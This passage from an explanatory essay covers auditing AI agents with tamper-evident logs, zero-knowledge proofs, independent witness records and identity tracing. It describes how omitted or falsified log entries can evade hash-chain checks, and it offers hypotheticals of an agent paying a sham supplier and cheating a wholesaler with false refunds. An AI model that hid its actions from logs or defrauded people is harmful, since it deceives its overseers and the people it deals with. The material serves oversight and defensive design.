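Now suppose every entry is correct, but the log leaves out a payment of $700. The root can't reveal this, because it covers only the entries the operator included. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for append-only agent logs, prevents anyone from secretly changing, deleting or reordering entries, but explicitly doesn't guarantee that every event reaches the log.

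Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested how much protection such a log gives. An agent's record usually comes from its harness, the software that calls tools for the model. The researchers gave one harness a hash chain, in which each entry contains a fingerprint of the previous one, and then made the harness falsify its record as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model hadn't produced. The hash chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

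Entries also go missing by accident. In 19 of 28 runs, SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, left some of the model's tool calls out of its saved records. It had rejected certain replies, such as those with several calls at once, and recorded neither the replies nor the rejections.

Reading the records more carefully didn't help much. The best-performing of three AI models flagged 49% of the records that Dai and colleagues had altered and 5% of those they hadn't. Panels of three people flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the unaltered ones. Comparing each record with a second one kept outside the harness worked far better. In the strictest test, this detected 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of the 84 unaltered records.

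For the purchasing agent, the card issuer could keep the second record. *HANSARD* (2026) proposes placing witnesses at points an agent has to pass to act, such as tool calls, and having each witness number what it sees. If the card issuer numbers the agent's payments and the log contains 41, 42 and 44, payment 43 is missing. The issuer also has to sign the last number of the period, because omitting the final payments would leave no gap. The operator can't assign the numbers, because it could delete a payment and renumber the rest. A program can check all this inside the proof, so the insurer needn't learn how many payments there were. These checks would still miss a payment made with another card.

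No single company handles all of the agent's messages to suppliers, so the insurer could check a random sample against the log instead. The sample has to come from the suppliers' records, because a sample from the log can't include messages the log is missing. Suppose the suppliers hold 200 messages and the log lacks four of them. If the insurer checks 50, it has a 69% chance of finding at least one of the four, but it will have read a quarter of the owner's messages. It could compare message fingerprints instead of the text, though it would still learn who her suppliers are.

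Showing that an agent obeyed the rules requires some independent record. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) proves this by comparing two possible histories with identical logs. In one, the agent did only what the log shows. In the other, it also did something forbidden, which the operator left out of the log. Anyone who sees only the log has to reach the same verdict on both, so they can't safely conclude that the agent obeyed the rules. Proving a violation is easier because one forbidden action is enough.

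Even a mismatch may not show who did what. In a constructed example from Zhao and colleagues, a company's signed log passes every check and lists three emails with attachments, while the mail server shows four. The agent may have sent the fourth, or a person using the same account may have. *Auditable Agents* (2026) adds that a log entry can be useless, for example if it records a database query but not what the agent asked for or received.

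A second record is also another copy of the owner's business information that someone could steal or search. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend including only the details needed to apply the rule and limiting who can see the record and for how long.

### Rules and suspicion

Suppose the log is now accurate and complete. It shows that the agent paid $480 a day to a supplier that opened last month and belongs to the operator's brother. The flour never arrived. All three rules hold, so the operator can make a valid proof. If an employee of the insurer read the log, they would probably ask about the new supplier, but the proof gives nobody a reason to look.

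A zero-knowledge proof can check the three rules because someone wrote them in advance, precisely enough to test with arithmetic. A suspicious activity report (SAR) depends on a person deciding that something looks wrong. That problem may be one nobody foresaw, and the evidence for it may not be in the records.

Most duties in banking and agent monitoring have a part that a rule can cover and a part that it can't.

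| Duty | What a rule can cover | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Bank verifies a customer | An authority has signed the customer's name and date of birth | Whether the customer is a front for someone else |
| Bank reports cash above $10,000 a day | The day's total | Whether several depositors are acting together |
| Bank screens payments against a sanctions list | An exact match of an account number | Whether a similar name belongs to the same person |
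| Bank reports structuring | Several deposits just below $10,000 | Whether the customer meant to avoid a report |
| Bank files SARs | The $5,000 minimum and the deadline | Whether the activity is suspicious |
| Provider enforces a user's permission | Limits on the sum, shop and date | Whether the purchase is what the user wanted |
| Provider gets human approval for grave actions | A signed approval of that exact action, given beforehand | Whether the person understood it |
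| Provider stops agents from revealing identities | No listed name or phone number in a message | Whether the remaining details identify someone |
| Provider reports a loss of control | The deadline | Whether the agent was out of control |

Identity checks are among the easiest to convert into zero-knowledge proofs. *Privacy-Preserving On-chain Permissioning for KYC-Compliant Decentralized Applications* (2025) describes a program that checks whether a credential belongs to the person presenting it and whether each attribute meets a stated condition. The person then proves that these checks succeeded.

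A provider could try to express suspicion as a rule by proving that a classifier gave every session a fraud score below 0.8. The proof would show that the classifier ran, but it wouldn't correct the classifier's mistakes. The rule would also give fraudsters a score to stay below, much as they can keep transactions below the $10,000 threshold.

A more useful remedy is to check old logs against new rules, which the commitment makes possible. The insurer has to write a rule before the operator can prove compliance with it, but not before the agent acts. If the insurer hears about the trick with the brother's company, it can write a new rule that limits payments to recently founded suppliers. The operator then has to prove that last year's log satisfies the new rule, and it can't rewrite the log because the insurer already holds the root. But the operator has to keep its old logs, and answering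 each new question reveals a little more about the owner's business.

Someone still has to read some records to find tricks that nobody has reported yet. The insurance contract could let an employee read the log after a complaint, or on a few randomly chosen days. That would expose part of the owner's business to one employee, but the insurer wouldn't need to collect every customer's log.

### Finding the person afterwards

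Suppose the owner used an anonymous credential with the wholesaler, and her agent then cheated it out of $5,000 by claiming refunds for goods that had arrived. The wholesaler knows that a real adult with a valid credential was behind the agent, but it doesn't know her name, which it needs to sue her.

Conditional disclosure would make the name available in such cases. The credential comes with the owner's encrypted name, and several parties hold parts of the key, which they may use only under a court order. When the owner signs up, she must also prove that the encrypted name matches the one in her credential, since otherwise she could encrypt a false name.

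The method Apple planned to use for its safety vouchers also works here. The key can be the point where a straight line crosses an axis. If a court office, a privacy regulator and the provider each receive a different point on the line, any two of them can find the key together, but none of them can find it alone.

China has built a national system that divides the information between two agencies instead of splitting a key. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) described the system before its planned launch in the third quarter of 2026. The paper's authors include the system's architect and staff of the organisations that run it. The Ministry of Public Security verifies a person's identity, partly by checking their face, and gives the State Information Center only a reference number. The center links that number to the person's agents without learning the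 name. Shops can see that an agent belongs to a verified person, but not who that person is. To trace an agent, a legal authority has to order the center to reveal the number, then order the ministry to reveal the name.

He and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses. Both agencies belong to the same state, which can compel both of them. No technical control blocks an improper request, and nobody notifies the person. Each agency may keep a record of its own step, but an overseer who could combine the two records could also identify people. They concede that a split key would resist abuse better. They chose not to use one because it would have required rebuilding the national identity service, and they expect that the state would appoint the key holders anyway.

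Tracing can also lead to the wrong person. The Chinese system verifies each person once and then lets them link any number of agents, so a fraudster needs to bribe only one person to act as the owner. Sub-agents can share their parent's key, and then nobody can tell from a signature which of them acted.

Critics see such arrangements as a back door. Security researchers, including several who later opposed Apple's photo checks, have argued since the 1990s against giving governments special access to encrypted data. They argue that stored keys attract thieves, the added complexity creates new flaws, and giving one government access makes it harder to refuse the next. He and his colleagues think that dividing the information between agencies largely answers the worry about theft and partly answers the one about complexity, but they admit that it doesn't address the worry about precedent.

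Supporters call it a safeguard because a cheated wholesaler has nobody to sue if agents can't be traced. They can also point out that learning the name behind one known act reveals far less than access to someone's messages. This argument is weaker if the agent uses the same identifier everywhere, as it does in the Chinese system. Shops could then combine their records into a profile of the agent, and a single order to disclose the name behind it would link that name to the whole profile. Using a different identifier at each shop would limit what an order reveals.

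Anonymity also has benefits that tracing could undermine. *Private Again* (2026), a law article, argues that an agent could shop for someone without revealing who they are, so the shop would lack the information it needs to discriminate. But the same anonymity would make any discrimination that did occur harder to prove.

Splitting the key achieves little if everyone who holds a part answers to the same ministry. Conditional disclosure is easier to defend if the holders are independent, each order covers a single act, and the authorities publish how often they trace people and later notify the people they traced. He and colleagues recommend an independent overseer, published statistics and legal powers that expire unless lawmakers renew them. Even with these safeguards, honest users have to accept that someone could one day identify them.

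### What the timing of proofs reveals

The timing of proofs and the kind of rule they cover can reveal some of what the log would have shown. If the agent proves its permission before every order, a week without proofs suggests that the restaurant has closed. A proof that the agent may buy alcohol probably means the owner is buying alcohol, even if it hides the amount.

The operator can avoid most of this by sending one proof covering all the rules every ten days, at a fixed time. The insurer may then learn of an overspend ten days late. For orders that need an immediate check, the agent could send extra proofs for purchases it never makes, so that an observer can't count the real ones. The extra proofs add little overhead, but the shop that receives a real order will still know about it. Gopalakrishna mentions grouping proofs and adding dummy traffic as possible remedies, but hasn't tested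 either.

### Who writes the rules

Proofs give more power to whoever writes the rules. If the insurer lowers its daily limit from $500 to $300, thousands of restaurants have to comply or lose their cover. A restaurant owner can explain an unusual deposit to a bank employee, but a proof check can't take her explanation into account. Gopalakrishna leaves open who should define the rules and what should happen when a proof fails. *Provable Compliance* warns that an institution that sets its own policy may choose one that doesn't meet its legal duties. It could then produce flawless evidence of having followed that policy.

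Supporters can reply that a written rule is easier to challenge than a bank employee's hunch. The owner can read the $300 limit, compare it with other insurers' limits and complain to a regulator, and each proof shows which version of the rule applied. This argument is convincing for spending limits but less so for blocked lists, since someone on the list may never find out. An independent body could inspect the list and hear appeals. A failed proof could also lead to a conversation with an employee instead of an automatic refusal.

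### Checks on matters nobody monitored before

People might also demand more checks if the checks were cheap and private. A landlord who would hesitate to ask for a tenant's bank statements might readily ask for a proof that she doesn't gamble. An employer could ask for proof that an applicant's agent had never contacted a trade union. Each proof would reveal only one fact and take little time to check, so embarrassment and expense would no longer stop people from asking.

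Privacy law may not help much if it focuses on the amount of data. Gopalakrishna argues that proofs fit the EU requirement to use no more personal data than a purpose needs. A yes-or-no answer about gambling easily meets that requirement, but the landlord arguably should not be asking.

Refusing to supply a proof may not be a real choice either. Linking an agent to a verified person is voluntary under current Chinese law, He and colleagues note, but the pressure to do so grows as more services require it. If most tenants supply the proof about gambling, a landlord will draw conclusions about those who don't.

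The best reply is that many companies already demand much more than a proof. An insurer that can't get a proof may insist on the whole log, so banning proofs could leave the restaurant owner with less privacy. Lawmakers could instead limit who may require a proof and what it may cover. For example, they could let an insurer ask about the risks it covers but bar a landlord from asking about gambling or penalising a tenant who refuses to answer. These limits would be hard to enforce because a check that stores almost no data leaves little evidence for a regulator to find. Requiring companies to publish every rule they ask people to prove they follow would at least show how far the checks had spread.
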